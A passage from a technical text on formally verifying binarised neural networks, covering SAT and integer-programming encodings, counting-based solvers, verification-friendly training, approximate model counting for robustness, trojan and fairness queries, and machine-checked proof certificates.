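The encoding turns a network with a few hundred neurons into a formula with millions of clauses. Narodytska and colleagues were the first to measure how solvers handle such formulas. Their network has four blocks, with 200 neurons in the first and 100 in each of the others, followed by an output block. They trained it on three sets of images. It reached an accuracy of 95.7% on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, 71% on a set where the digits appear at random angles, and 70% on a set where the digits have a patch of a black-and-white photograph behind them.

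The experiment used 200 test images from each set, 20 per digit, all of which the network classified correctly. The query was whether changing each pixel by at most ε brightness steps out of 255 could produce a wrong label, with ε equal to 1, 3 or 5. The solver had 300 seconds per query. The formulas averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses, and the largest had about 3 million variables and 12 million clauses.

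These formulas would be much larger if every pixel's bit were free. A neuron in the first block reads 784 pixels, so with a threshold of about half that number, its sequential counter would need about 307,000 auxiliary variables. The block's 200 neurons would need 61 million. The real formulas are much smaller, probably because a change of a few brightness steps leaves most bits fixed, which lets the solver drop those literals from the count.

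Narodytska and colleagues compared three methods. The first ran Glucose, a SAT solver, on the whole formula. The second encoded the neurons as linear inequalities over whole numbers and solved them with SCIP, an integer-programming solver. The third, counterexample-guided search, used the SAT encoding but split the formula in two. The table shows how many of the 200 queries each method solved, with the mean time for the solved queries in brackets. A query counts as solved if the method found a counterexample or a proof.

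| Images | ε | SAT | Integer programming | Counterexample-guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain digits | 1 | 180 (77 s) | 130 (32 s) | 171 (34 s) |
| Plain digits | 3 | 187 (78 s) | 148 (29 s) | 181 (35 s) |
| Plain digits | 5 | 191 (80 s) | 165 (29 s) | 188 (36 s) |
| Rotated digits | 1 | 179 (57 s) | 125 (11 s) | 197 (14 s) |
| Rotated digits | 3 | 193 (62 s) | 155 (9 s) | 198 (14 s) |
| Rotated digits | 5 | 196 (63 s) | 170 (11 s) | 198 (14 s) |
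| Photo background | 1 | 191 (18 s) | 143 (41 s) | 191 (13 s) |
| Photo background | 3 | 107 (44 s) | 67 (53 s) | 119 (45 s) |
| Photo background | 5 | 104 (49 s) | 70 (54 s) | 116 (47 s) |

Of the 1,800 queries, plain SAT solved 1,528, integer programming 1,173 and counterexample-guided search 1,559. The mean times exclude queries that a method failed to solve, and integer programming failed on far more than the other two methods. Its low means on the first two sets therefore do not show that it was the fastest method there.

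Many of the solved queries ended in a counterexample. Narodytska and colleagues report the number of proofs only for the images with a photo background. At ε = 1, both SAT methods proved 138 of the 200 images robust, and integer programming proved 96. At ε = 5, counterexample-guided search solved 116 queries but proved robustness in only 4 of them. A larger ε gives the solver more counterexamples to find, which probably explains why the number of solved queries rises with ε for the plain and rotated digits. The search procedure also favours counterexamples, because it first changes only the half of the pixels that most influence the network's scores, and tries all pixels only if it finds no counterexample that way.

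### Splitting the network in two

In counterexample-guided search, one formula describes the permitted inputs and the first block. The other describes the rest of the network and the condition that the label is wrong. The two formulas share only the variables for the first block's 200 outputs. The search then repeats these steps:

1. The solver finds a permitted input and the outputs that the first block produces for it. If there is none left, the network is robust and the search ends.
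2. It fixes these outputs in the second formula and checks whether a wrong label is possible. If so, the input is a counterexample and the search ends.
3. Otherwise the solver returns an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the fixed outputs that is enough to rule out a wrong label. A new clause in the first formula then requires at least one output in the core to have a different value.

With a smaller core, each failure excludes more patterns. If the core contains 30 of the 200 outputs, the new clause excludes all 2¹⁷⁰ patterns that agree with those 30 values. The search must end because there are finitely many patterns and each round excludes at least one.

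One round is enough for the small network with neurons h₁ and h₂. When only x₂ can change, the first block always makes h₁ true and h₂ false. A wrong label requires ¬h₁ ∨ h₂, and both values are needed to rule it out, so both belong to the core. The new clause (¬h₁ ∨ h₂) makes the first formula unsatisfiable, which proves the network robust.

Splitting the network cut the mean time on the rotated digits from about 60 seconds to 14. On the plain digits, the solver answered slightly fewer queries with the split than with the undivided formula. Both methods still involved millions of clauses.

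### Counting inside the solver

Counting with clauses is inefficient. For a neuron with 100 inputs and k = 50, the sequential counter has 5,000 auxiliary variables, and unit propagation has set them one by one by the time all inputs have values. A program that counted the true literals directly would need at most 100 additions.

In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020), Jia and Rinard therefore moved the counting from the formula into the solver. Their solver, MiniSatCS, extends MiniSat, a compact SAT solver that many researchers build on. MiniSatCS stores each neuron as one constraint and keeps a running count of the literals known to be true or false. When a variable receives a value, the solver updates only the constraints that contain it.

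The solver can make two kinds of deduction from these counts. For a neuron q ⇔ "at least k of n literals are true", they are:

- **Target-inferring**, from the inputs to the output. Once k literals are true, q must be true. Once n − k + 1 literals are false, q must be false.
- **Operand-inferring**, from the output and some inputs to the other inputs. If q is true and n − k literals are false, all the others must be true. If q is false and k − 1 literals are true, all the others must be false.

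(MiniSatCS stores its constraints in the equivalent form "at most b".) Take a neuron that needs at least 3 of 5 literals:

| Known values | Literals true | Literals false | Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| l₁ true; l₂, l₃ false | 1 | 2 | none |
| l₁ true; l₂, l₃, l₄ false | 1 | 3 | q is false |
| l₁ true; l₂, l₃ false; q true | 1 | 2 | l₄ and l₅ are true |
| l₁, l₂ true; q false | 2 | 0 | l₃, l₄ and l₅ are false |
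| l₁, l₂, l₃ true | 3 | 0 | q is true |

Each of these deductions corresponds to a clause in the direct encoding, the one without auxiliary variables. In the third row, for example, the clause (¬q ∨ l₂ ∨ l₃ ∨ l₄) forces l₄ to be true. To learn from a conflict, the solver needs only the earlier values that led to each deduction, and the corresponding clause lists them. Conflict-driven clause learning therefore works as it would with the direct encoding, but the solver doesn't have to store the encoding's clauses.

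One advantage of the auxiliary variables in a sequential counter is that a learned clause can refer to a partial count, such as "at least 20 of the first 40 literals are true". MiniSatCS has no variables for partial counts, so its learned clauses can contain only variables for neurons and inputs. Counting inside the solver may not be faster on every problem, but it was on all the networks that Jia and Rinard tested.

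They report that it made verification more than a hundred times faster than with an unmodified SAT solver. MiniSatCS's times were also several orders of magnitude shorter than those Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues had published for a network with the same layers. The second comparison doesn't isolate the solver's effect, because the two groups trained their networks and encoded the pixels differently.

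### Training a network that is easier to verify

An input with weight 0 drops out of a neuron's count, so a network with many zero weights gives shorter constraints. Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues had produced zeros by ternary quantisation, which sets a weight to 0 when the underlying real-valued weight is smaller in magnitude than a chosen threshold. Jia and Rinard found that this method leaves convolutional layers dense, even when most of the network's weights are zero.

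Their small network for digits has two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. The third layer contains about 94% of the weights, so it largely determines the overall sparsity. The second layer has only 8,192 weights but applies them at 49 positions in the image, producing 1,568 neurons with up to 256 inputs each. Ternary quantisation set 40% of this layer's weights to zero, leaving about 154 inputs per neuron.

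Jia and Rinard's alternative, BinMask, gives every weight W a second trainable number M, the mask. The network uses the sign of W as the weight if M is zero or positive, and 0 if M is negative. This separates the decision to keep a weight from the choice of its sign. Training starts with every mask positive and gradually pushes the masks down, so the less important weights become 0. In the second layer of the digit network, BinMask set 90% of the weights to zero, which left about 26 inputs per neuron.

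The two versions of the network had similar overall sparsity (81% and 84%) and accuracy (97.59% and 97.35%). On 40 test images with ε = 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the mean solving time fell from 756 seconds with ternary quantisation to 0.002 seconds with BinMask. With ternary quantisation, 15% of the queries reached the one-hour limit. The solver proved about half of the images robust for the BinMask network and none for the ternary network, so part of the speed-up may be due to the BinMask network being more robust.

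BinMask was not enough for a larger network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers. When Jia and Rinard trained this network on digits without any defence against attacks, about 70% of the queries reached the limit with either method. The neurons' thresholds averaged more than 100, so the solver had to fix many literals before it could deduce anything.

They therefore added a penalty on large thresholds to the training objective, which they call cardinality bound decay. For a constraint with threshold b, the penalty is

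η × max(b − 5, 0)

where η controls its strength. A low threshold helps in several ways. The sequential counter becomes smaller. A solver that counts can also decide the neuron sooner, because "at most 5 of 100" is false as soon as six literals are true. The output is more predictable too. If each literal were an independent coin toss, an "at most b" neuron would be hardest to predict when b is half the number of inputs, and at b = 5 with 100 inputs it would almost always be off.

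The next table shows the effect on the larger network, which Jia and Rinard trained on images altered by an attack so that it would learn to resist small changes. The images come from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The solving times are means over 40 images. The last column gives verifiable accuracy on the full test set, which they measured only for networks that averaged less than a second per image.

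| Images | η | Mean threshold | Mean solving time | Accuracy | Verifiable accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ε = 0.3 | 0 | 148.3 | 2,443 s | 98.88% | – |
| Digits, ε = 0.3 | 0.00001 | 4.3 | 33 s | 97.37% | – |
| Digits, ε = 0.3 | 0.0001 | 3.2 | 0.009 s | 96.97% | 69.04% |
| Digits, ε = 0.3 | 0.0005 | 2.7 | 0.005 s | 96.26% | 72.48% |
| Photographs, ε = 8/255 | 0 | 123.8 | 206 s | 53.91% | – |
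| Photographs, ε = 8/255 | 0.00001 | 3.1 | 0.010 s | 40.80% | 19.28% |
| Photographs, ε = 8/255 | 0.0001 | 2.7 | 0.009 s | 38.75% | 18.81% |
| Photographs, ε = 8/255 | 0.0005 | 2.1 | 0.009 s | 35.17% | 20.08% |

The first network's mean of 2,443 seconds understates its difficulty, because 65% of its queries reached the one-hour limit. The strongest penalty reduced the mean to 0.005 seconds but lowered accuracy on digits by 2.6 percentage points. On photographs it lowered accuracy by almost 19 points, about a third of the original accuracy, and even the weakest penalty lowered it by 13. The penalty also made the network more robust. Without it, the solver reached an answer for 95% of the 40 photographs but could not prove any of them robust. Jia and Rinard trained each network only once, so the small differences between rows may be chance.

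A few neurons with large thresholds may be enough to slow down the whole search, even when the mean threshold is low. When the penalty was combined with ternary quantisation on the undefended digit network, the mean threshold fell to 4.3, but at least one neuron kept a threshold of about 146, and the mean solving time was 886 seconds. With BinMask and the penalty, the mean threshold was 3.8, the largest was about 22, and the mean solving time was 0.66 seconds.

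Training also affected speed more than the choice of solver did. On the digit network trained with the strongest penalty, ordinary MiniSat with sequential counters took 0.24 seconds per image, about 10,000 times faster than MiniSatCS on the same architecture trained without the penalty. A user who can retrain the network can therefore speed up verification much more than one who must verify it as it stands.

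The fast solver also exposed a weakness in training. The sign function is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is useless. Training and the attack that generates altered images both use the gradient of a smoother function instead. With the usual choice of function, the larger photograph network withstood the attack on 22.79% of test images, but the solver proved only 11.13% robust. About half of the apparently robust images had counterexamples that the attack had missed. Jia and Rinard then used a smoother replacement and adjusted its steepness during training to make the attack as strong as possible, which raised verifiable accuracy to 20.08%. Adding counterexamples from the solver during the last ten rounds of training raised it to 22.55%.

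### Could existing solvers already count?

One reviewer for NeurIPS, which accepted the paper and published its reviews, objected that other kinds of solver could already handle cardinality constraints without auxiliary variables. The examples were constraint-programming solvers, which have built-in rules for many types of constraint, and pseudo-Boolean solvers, which work with linear inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1. Some of these solvers extend MiniSat. The reviewer also noted that some encodings, such as cardinality networks, were smaller than the sequential counter, and considered the manuscript not ready for publication without comparisons with these alternatives.

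Jia and Rinard replied that a neuron needs a *reified* constraint, whose truth value is a variable, and that earlier SAT solvers with built-in counting supported only plain constraints. They also tested cardinality networks on three digit-recognition networks and found MiniSatCS about 150, 55 and 90 times faster. The reviewer welcomed the new experiments but still asked them to drop their claim to be the first to handle reified constraints natively. Another reviewer agreed that alternatives existed but supported acceptance because the paper applied the idea to binarised networks.

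The distinction between plain and reified constraints matters less than the reply suggests. If q counts as 1 when true and 0 when false, two linear inequalities describe the whole neuron:

l₁ + … + lₙ ≥ k × q

l₁ + … + lₙ ≤ (k − 1) + (n − k + 1) × q

When q is 1, the first inequality requires at least k true literals, and the second has no effect because it allows up to n. When q is 0, the first has no effect, and the second allows at most k − 1. Any pseudo-Boolean solver can therefore accept a binarised neuron without auxiliary variables.

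The published paper contains an equivalent pair of inequalities and tests them with RoundingSat, a pseudo-Boolean solver. It also includes Z3, a general SMT solver that translates such constraints into sorting circuits when needed. These are some of the mean times over 40 images, with a limit of one hour per image:

| Network | MiniSatCS | RoundingSat | Z3 | MiniSat with sequential counters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
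| Photographs, small, ternary | 0.27 s | 0.36 s | 412 s | 327 s |
| Photographs, large, BinMask and penalty | 1.4 s | 19 s | 3,515 s | 168 s |
| Digits, large, BinMask and penalty | 0.66 s | 34 s | 147 s | 226 s |
| Digits, large, ternary and penalty, trained against attacks | 0.034 s | 2.9 s | 2.1 s | 174 s |

MiniSatCS was the fastest solver in every comparison that Jia and Rinard ran, by factors of 1.35 to about 5,100. On three of the photograph networks, RoundingSat took only 1.35 to 2.1 times as long, but two of those ratios are hard to interpret because both solvers reached the time limit on some images. RoundingSat also had a lower mean time than MiniSat with sequential counters on all ten networks where Jia and Rinard tested both, though on one network the difference was small.

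These results partly support the reviewer. On the first network in the table, an existing solver already provided nearly all of the speed-up over clauses. On the other three, MiniSatCS was still 13 to 86 times faster than RoundingSat, so its specialised counting did help. Yang and colleagues later built constraints of this kind into another SAT solver, CryptoMiniSat, and their version also produces checkable proofs.

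### Integer programming in 2025

The same pair of inequalities appears in integer programming, which maximises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities, with some or all variables restricted to whole numbers. In *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, Kim and Luedtke (2025) maximise the margin by which another class beats the predicted one. If the maximum is zero or less, no permitted input changes the label. The solver can stop early if it finds an input with a positive margin or proves that none exists.

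To get such an upper limit, the solver lets the variables take any value between 0 and 1. This makes the problem much easier, and its maximum is at least as large as the true one. If the limit is still positive, the solver picks a variable, sets it to 0 in one branch and 1 in the other, and repeats the calculation in each.

Fractional values of q make the neuron constraints very loose. For a neuron with 100 inputs and k = 50, setting q to 0.5 gives a lower limit of 25 true literals and an upper limit of 74.5. Nearly any ordinary input falls between these limits, so the constraint excludes almost nothing until the solver branches on q. The constraints are loose because q has a large coefficient, which is needed to switch the inequality off in one of the two cases. Such inequalities are known as big-M constraints.

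Earlier integer-programming studies solved a separate problem for each wrong class, nine for digits. Kim and Luedtke improved the formulation by combining these into a single problem. They added a 0/1 variable for each wrong class and required exactly one to be 1, so the solver chooses the class.

They also derive extra inequalities, working from the first layer to the last. Some neurons have the same output for every permitted input, so the program can replace their variables with constants. For pairs of the remaining neurons, it looks for combinations of outputs that can never occur. For example, xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 means that neurons i and j are never both on. To test an inequality, the program solves a smaller problem that covers only one layer and contains no big-M constraints. The results for one layer narrow the possibilities for the next. These inequalities exclude no real behaviour of the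 network, so the method remains exact.

Their benchmark consists of nine MNIST networks with two to four hidden layers and error rates between 2.3% and 7.5%. They chose ten images per network and searched for the largest ε that each method could verify, which concentrates the tests on difficult values. The solver was Gurobi, with a one-hour limit. Most tests measure the change to an image as the sum of the changes to all pixels, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, rather than as the largest change to a single pixel.

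The single-problem formulation solved 376 of 445 queries, with a typical time (a form of geometric mean) of 212 seconds. Replacing neurons that have a fixed output with constants raised the number solved to 388 and cut the time to 41 seconds. Adding the inequalities for pairs raised it to 431 and cut the time to 25 seconds. The typical number of branches fell from about 9,200 to 7. On the largest network, the average total change that the solver could verify rose from 0.64 with nine separate problems to 2.17 with one problem and 3.88 with all the inequalities, which is still less than the change from turning four pixels from black to white.

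Tighter constraints do not always save time. Kim and Luedtke also tested inequalities from earlier work by Han and Gómez, which describe a single neuron as tightly as linear inequalities can. On the main benchmark, these slowed verification and hardly improved the upper limits. On Han and Gómez's smaller networks, they improved the limits, but not enough to make up for the extra computation.

For robustness defined by the largest change to any one pixel, Kim and Luedtke tested one network with hidden layers of 200, 100 and 100 neurons. The full method solved 44 of 49 queries, while the single-problem formulation alone solved 38. The typical time fell from 99 seconds to 45. Constants alone gave no improvement here. The average ε that the full method could verify was 0.032, about eight brightness steps.

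These results make the 2018 ranking of SAT above integer programming less secure, but they don't overturn it, because Kim and Luedtke compared integer programs only with one another. Narodytska and colleagues used a different solver, SCIP, and a formulation without the extra inequalities, so their result may reflect that formulation more than integer programming in general. SAT-based methods have also improved since 2018, and Kim and Luedtke did not run MiniSatCS.

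The published times don't give a fair comparison of the two kinds of solver. One of Kim and Luedtke's networks has the same hidden layers as the 2018 network, but it takes all 256 brightness levels as input where the earlier one takes a single bit per pixel, and they tested it only with the summed measure of change. Jia and Rinard's times of a few milliseconds come from networks they trained to be easy to verify, while Kim and Luedtke used a standard training method. A fair test would run both kinds of solver on the same networks and queries. It could also include the inequalities for pairs of neurons in the SAT solver's formula, since xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 is equivalent to the clause (¬xᵢ ∨ ¬xⱼ).

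## Can counterexamples be counted and the solver's answer be checked?

For most trained networks, a robustness query has a counterexample. Training lowers the average error but rarely removes every mistake, so a mistake near a given image is unsurprising. In *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) set up 960 robustness queries on small binarised networks, and 835 of them had a counterexample. The solver returns "satisfiable" whether a network fails on three of the permitted images or on a third of them.

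Baluta and colleagues ask how many permitted inputs violate the property, a problem they call quantitative verification. The inputs are bits, so each counterexample is one assignment to the formula's input variables. The task is then model counting, or counting a formula's solutions. Auxiliary variables that the inputs don't determine can inflate the count. For example, the clauses that Baluta and colleagues generate for "x₁ and x₃ are both true" have two solutions instead of one. They therefore count only distinct assignments to the input variables.

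Counting counterexamples exactly is believed to be much harder than finding one. Baluta and colleagues prove that exact counting is #P-hard for binarised networks, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any propositional formula. Random testing can estimate the number when counterexamples are common, but it tends to miss rare ones.

### Halving the solutions at random

Approximate counting uses XOR constraints, which fix whether the number of true variables in a given set is odd or even. To create a random constraint, the counter includes each input variable in the set independently with probability 1/2, then chooses odd or even with equal probability. Each solution then satisfies the constraint with probability 1/2.

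Any two solutions also satisfy a random XOR constraint independently of each other. They differ in at least one variable, and the coin toss for that variable decides whether they give the XOR the same value. The constraint therefore splits a large set of solutions roughly in half, however they are arranged. Fixing one input bit would not reliably do this, because all the counterexamples might have the same value for that bit.

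The neuron "at least two of p₁, ¬p₂ and p₃" is on for four of the eight possible inputs p₁p₂p₃: 100, 001, 101 and 111. The constraint "an odd number of p₁ and p₂ are true" keeps 100 and 101, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4, which is correct. The constraint "an odd number of p₁, p₂ and p₃ are true" keeps three of the four inputs, so the estimate is 2 × 3 = 6. The method needs larger numbers and several attempts to be reliable.

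Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi turned this idea into a program, ApproxMC, in *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter* (2013). The current version takes a tolerance ε (unrelated to the ε of robustness) and an error probability δ, and works as follows:

1. It computes a limit, 9.84 × (1 + ε/(1 + ε)) × (1 + 1/ε)². If the formula has fewer solutions than this, it lists them all and returns the exact number.
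2. Otherwise it adds random XOR constraints until fewer solutions than the limit remain. If m constraints leave c solutions, the estimate is 2ᵐ × c.
3. It repeats step 2 with new constraints and returns the median of the estimates.

If N is the true number of solutions, the returned count satisfies

Pr[ N/(1 + ε) ≤ count ≤ (1 + ε) × N ] ≥ 1 − δ.

With the usual settings, ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, the program uses a limit of 73 and nine rounds, and its count is within a factor of 1.8 of the truth with probability at least 80%. A single round misses this range with probability at most 0.36. The median misses it only if at least five of the nine rounds do, which has a probability of at most 0.19. With seven rounds, the bound would be 0.22, which is above δ.

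*Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 180 solutions, which are the ways of placing two pigeons in five holes without sharing. There are more than 20 because a pigeon may occupy several holes. One XOR constraint leaves about 90 solutions, which is above the limit, and a second leaves about 45. If exactly 46 remain, the estimate is 4 × 46 = 184. ApproxMC returned 184, although the guarantee allowed anything from 100 to 324.

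A smaller ε makes the counter slower. At ε = 0.1, the limit rises to about 1,300 solutions per round. When Baluta and colleagues made this change on three formulas, the counter took about 16 times as long, but the counts changed by less than 10%.

### Robustness, trojans and fairness

Baluta and colleagues built a tool, NPAQ, that encodes binarised networks as formulas and passes them to ApproxMC. They trained networks with four architectures, from two hidden layers of 50 and 20 neurons up to three of 200, 100 and 100. The networks had between 6,280 and 51,410 parameters. NPAQ solved 97.1% of the 1,056 formulas within the limit of 24 hours per formula. The largest formulas it could handle had about 3.5 million variables and 6.2 million clauses.

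The robustness queries use handwritten digits shrunk to 10 × 10 black-and-white pixels and count the misclassified images that differ from a given one in a few pixels. The table shows the share of images at these distances that are misclassified, averaged over 30 test images. The first count covers all images with up to two flipped pixels, and the others cover images with exactly three, four or five.

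| Hidden layers | Accuracy | Up to 2 flips | 3 flips | 4 flips | 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | 11.1% | 16.5% | 17.5% | 22.3% |
| 50, 20 | 79% | 15.6% | 21.7% | 23.7% | 27.9% |
| 100, 50 | 80% | 10.3% | 14.9% | 16.3% | 24.0% |
| 200, 100, 100 | 88% | 13.2% | 16.0% | 21.2% | 38.7% |

The most accurate network also had the largest share of counterexamples at five flips, though 17 of its 30 queries timed out there.

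These queries are small enough to answer without a solver. Only 5,051 images are within two flips of a given one, and 75,287,520 are exactly five flips away. Running the largest network on every image five flips away gives the exact count of counterexamples among them. This takes about 4 trillion additions, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes.

An exact count would also have helped with the next experiment, in which Baluta and colleagues retrained the networks on attacked images. In 11 of 16 comparisons, the original network had fewer counterexamples than the retrained one. But the guarantee allows each count to be off by a factor of 1.8, so it establishes which of two networks has more counterexamples only when their counts differ by a factor of more than 3.24. None of the 16 pairs differ by even a factor of 2. The ranking may well be right anyway, since the counter is usually more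 accurate than its guarantee.

The trojan queries have far more inputs. In a trojan attack, someone trains the network to give a chosen label to any image that contains a small pattern, the trigger. The query counts the images with the trigger that receive this label, out of 2⁹⁶ possible images. In one network with 100 hidden neurons, the attack worked on 77.7% of the test images with the trigger but only 0.19% of all possible images with it. Nearly all of those possible images look like noise, so the second figure mostly measures how often the attack works on noise.

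The fairness queries use networks that predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The formula contains two copies of the network, whose inputs differ only in one attribute, such as gender. In the network with one hidden layer, changing "female" to "male" raised the predicted income class for 9.1% of inputs and lowered it for 2.1%. In the largest network, the change raised it for 5.8% and lowered it for 10.2%. These counts weight every combination of attributes equally, including combinations that few real people have. Baluta and colleagues suggest weighted counting as a remedy but leave it to future work.

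Random sampling could also have estimated most of these shares. Even the smallest share in the trojan experiments, 0.15%, would produce about 15 hits among 10,000 random images. Approximate counting is more useful when counterexamples are so rare that a random sample contains none, since the sample then can't show whether there are very few or none at all.

### Exact counts from decision diagrams

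A binary decision diagram represents a formula as a graph. Each node tests one variable and has one exit for "true" and one for "false", and every path ends at 1 or 0. Identical parts of the graph appear only once. To count the solutions, a program works backwards from the ends and adds the counts from each node's two exits, doubling a count for every variable that the path skips. This takes time proportional to the size of the diagram.

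In *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) use this method on networks with real weights but binary inputs and activations. One of their neurons is on when 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52. If C is 0, at least one of A and B must be 1, which gives three solutions. If C is 1, A and B must both be 1, which gives one more. The neuron is therefore on for four of its eight possible inputs.

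However, the diagram can grow exponentially when many neurons are combined. For a single neuron that needs at least k of n literals to be true, the diagram has roughly k × (n − k) nodes. In *BDD4BNN*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) built diagrams for binarised networks with up to 200 hidden neurons and 784 inputs, for limited sets of permitted inputs. They report that their tool, which counts exactly, was 5 to 1,340 times faster than NPAQ.

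### Proof steps for a neuron

An "unsatisfiable" answer or a count needs a certificate, a record of the solver's reasoning that a simpler program can check. For ordinary SAT solvers, the certificate lists the learned clauses in order and ends with the empty clause, which no assignment satisfies. The checker tests each clause by assuming that all the clause's literals are false and applying unit propagation to the earlier clauses. If this produces a contradiction, the clause follows from the earlier ones.

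This format has no step for deductions made by counting a neuron's literals, so solvers such as MiniSatCS cannot use it. Yang and colleagues added such a step and built a solver, CryptoMiniSat-BNN, that writes proofs that include it. They started from CryptoMiniSat because it already handled XOR constraints, which approximate counting needs, by solving them as linear equations through elimination. The new solver makes the same deductions about neurons as MiniSatCS but explains them with shorter clauses. Suppose a neuron needs 50 true literals, 60 are true, and its output is set to false. Any 50 of the true literals are enough to explain the conflict, so CryptoMiniSat-BNN puts only 50 in the clause, while MiniSatCS puts in all 60.

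The new proof step derives a clause from one neuron constraint and any variables whose values are already settled. The solver writes these steps only for deductions it uses when analysing a conflict, which keeps the proof short. A second program then adds hints about which earlier clauses each step needs, and cake_xlrup-BNN checks the result.

Yang and colleagues formally verified the checker down to its machine code. Their machine-checked proof shows that it accepts a certificate only if the formula is unsatisfiable, so bugs in the solver or in the program that adds the hints cannot make it accept a false result. The proof does not cover mistakes in translating the network into the formula.

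### A small refutation

Yang and colleagues illustrate the format with a formula that has three clauses, an XOR constraint and a neuron:

- Clause 1: (p₁ ∨ ¬p₂)
- Clause 2: (¬p₁ ∨ p₃)
- Clause 3: (¬q)
- XOR constraint: an odd number of p₁, p₂ and p₃ are true
- Neuron: q ⇔ at least two of p₁, ¬p₂ and p₃ are true

Clause 3 turns the neuron off, so at most one of the neuron's three literals can be true. The solver guesses that p₃ is true. The other two literals must then be false, so p₁ is false and p₂ is true, which contradicts clause 1. The proof records this conflict in steps 4 to 6 and then finishes without another guess.

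| Step | New clause | Why it follows |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | (¬p₁ ∨ ¬p₃) | If p₁ and p₃ were both true, the neuron would be on, against clause 3 |
| 5 | (p₂ ∨ ¬p₃) | If ¬p₂ and p₃ were both true, the neuron would be on, against clause 3 |
| 6 | (¬p₃) | If p₃ were true, steps 4 and 5 would make p₁ false and p₂ true, against clause 1 |
| 7 | (¬p₁) | Clause 2 and step 6 |
| 8 | (¬p₂) | Clause 1 and step 7 |
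| 9 | (p₁ ∨ p₂ ∨ p₃) | The XOR constraint rules out all three being false, since zero is even |
| 10 | empty clause | Steps 6, 7 and 8 make every literal in step 9 false |

Steps 4 and 5 use the new rule. For step 4, the checker sets p₁ and p₃ to true and q to false, then counts the neuron's true literals. It finds two, so q would have to be true, which contradicts the assignment. Step 9 uses a similar rule for XOR constraints, and the remaining steps are ordinary unit propagation.

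### How many proofs passed the check

Yang and colleagues tested the solver on 960 robustness queries from Baluta and colleagues. The networks in these queries have at most 400 hidden neurons and take only 100 pixels as input. Of the queries, 125 have no counterexample and so need a proof. The next table compares three ways of producing and checking these proofs, with a limit of 500 seconds.

| Encoding | Solver and checker | Solved | Solved and checked |
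|---|---|---|---|
| Clauses | CaDiCaL, cake_lpr | 77 | 77 |
| Pseudo-Boolean inequalities | RoundingSat, VeriPB | 123 | 67 |
| Neuron constraints | CryptoMiniSat-BNN, cake_xlrup-BNN | 125 | 124 |

RoundingSat solved nearly every query, but VeriPB could confirm only about half of its proofs in time. Yang and colleagues ran an unverified version of VeriPB, although a formally verified one exists. With clauses, the checker confirmed every proof that CaDiCaL found, but CaDiCaL failed to solve 48 queries. On the queries that both routes completed, solving and checking with neuron constraints was on average 9 times faster than with clauses and 18 times faster than with inequalities.

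Yang and colleagues also found a bug in CryptoMiniSat-BNN when they ran the benchmark through the certificate checker. They describe it as hard to detect by ordinary testing. When a neuron was off, the solver negated every literal to keep the constraint in its usual "at least" form, but it did not update the lists of which counters to change when a variable receives a value. As a result, it miscounted and drew false conclusions.

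### Certifying a count

A counting certificate has to show that each round of the algorithm was correct. In the format that Tan and colleagues designed, each round records:

- the number m of XOR constraints
- enough solutions with m − 1 constraints to reach the limit, which shows that m − 1 were too few
- all solutions with m constraints

The checker tests every listed solution. It then adds clauses that exclude the solutions in the last list and requires a proof that the remaining formula is unsatisfiable, which shows that the list is complete. The certificate does not need to record how the counter found m, because adding a constraint cannot increase the number of solutions. The usual settings give nine rounds, so a count normally needs nine proofs of unsatisfiability.

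No certificate can show that the coin tosses were random, so the counter and the checker read the same random bits from an outside source, which the user has to trust. Tan and colleagues also proved the algorithm's guarantee in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs. If the bits are random, the checker accepts a count outside the permitted range with probability at most δ.

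Their work uncovered several errors in ApproxMC and the solver it uses. The solver had a bug in its handling of XOR constraints, ApproxMC's random bits were slightly biased, and some random seeds could trigger an infinite loop. The published proof of the guarantee also omitted the condition that ε must be at most 1.

Yang and colleagues extended this method to neuron constraints and ran it on all 960 queries, with a limit of 5,000 seconds. The extended version produced and checked a count for 827 queries (86%). The earlier version, which encodes neurons as clauses, did so for 41 (4%). It finished 663 counts, but most of its certificates were too large to check because they had to include a value for every auxiliary variable in every listed solution. Neuron constraints need no auxiliary variables. On the queries that both versions certified, the new version was 218 times faster on average,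 but that average covers at most 41 queries.

Writing certificates moderately reduced the number of queries the new counter finished, from 868 to 832. The best competing counter, which uses pseudo-Boolean inequalities and writes no certificates, finished 816.

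## Why does a network with real-valued weights need linear real arithmetic?

Counting true literals gives a neuron's sum only when all its weights have the same magnitude. With 100 binary inputs, weights of 1 and −1 allow only 101 different sums, but real weights can give 2¹⁰⁰. A ReLU also passes the exact value of a positive sum to the next layer, whereas a sign function passes a single bit.

The inputs may be real numbers too. A computer stores each number in finitely many bits, so a propositional formula is possible in principle. However, it has to describe every step of the arithmetic bit by bit. According to Albarghouthi, machine arithmetic is harder for solvers in practice than linear real arithmetic, which is why most encodings treat the numbers as real.

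### Why a grid of test points is not enough

Testing the network on a fine grid of inputs may look like a simpler option. Consider a network with one input and three ReLUs:

f(x) = 100 ReLU(x − 0.44) − 200 ReLU(x − 0.45) + 100 ReLU(x − 0.46)

The network's output is 0 at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, but between x = 0.44 and x = 0.46 it rises to 1 and falls back to 0. The property "the output stays below 0.5" holds at all eleven grid points but fails at x = 0.45.

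A grid can support a proof if the user also knows how steeply the output can change. The slope here never exceeds 100, and every input is within half the spacing of a grid point. If the output is 0 at every grid point and the points are less than 0.01 apart, the output stays below 0.5 everywhere. That takes about 100 points for one input, but a grid with 100 values for each of 784 pixels has 10¹⁵⁶⁸ points.

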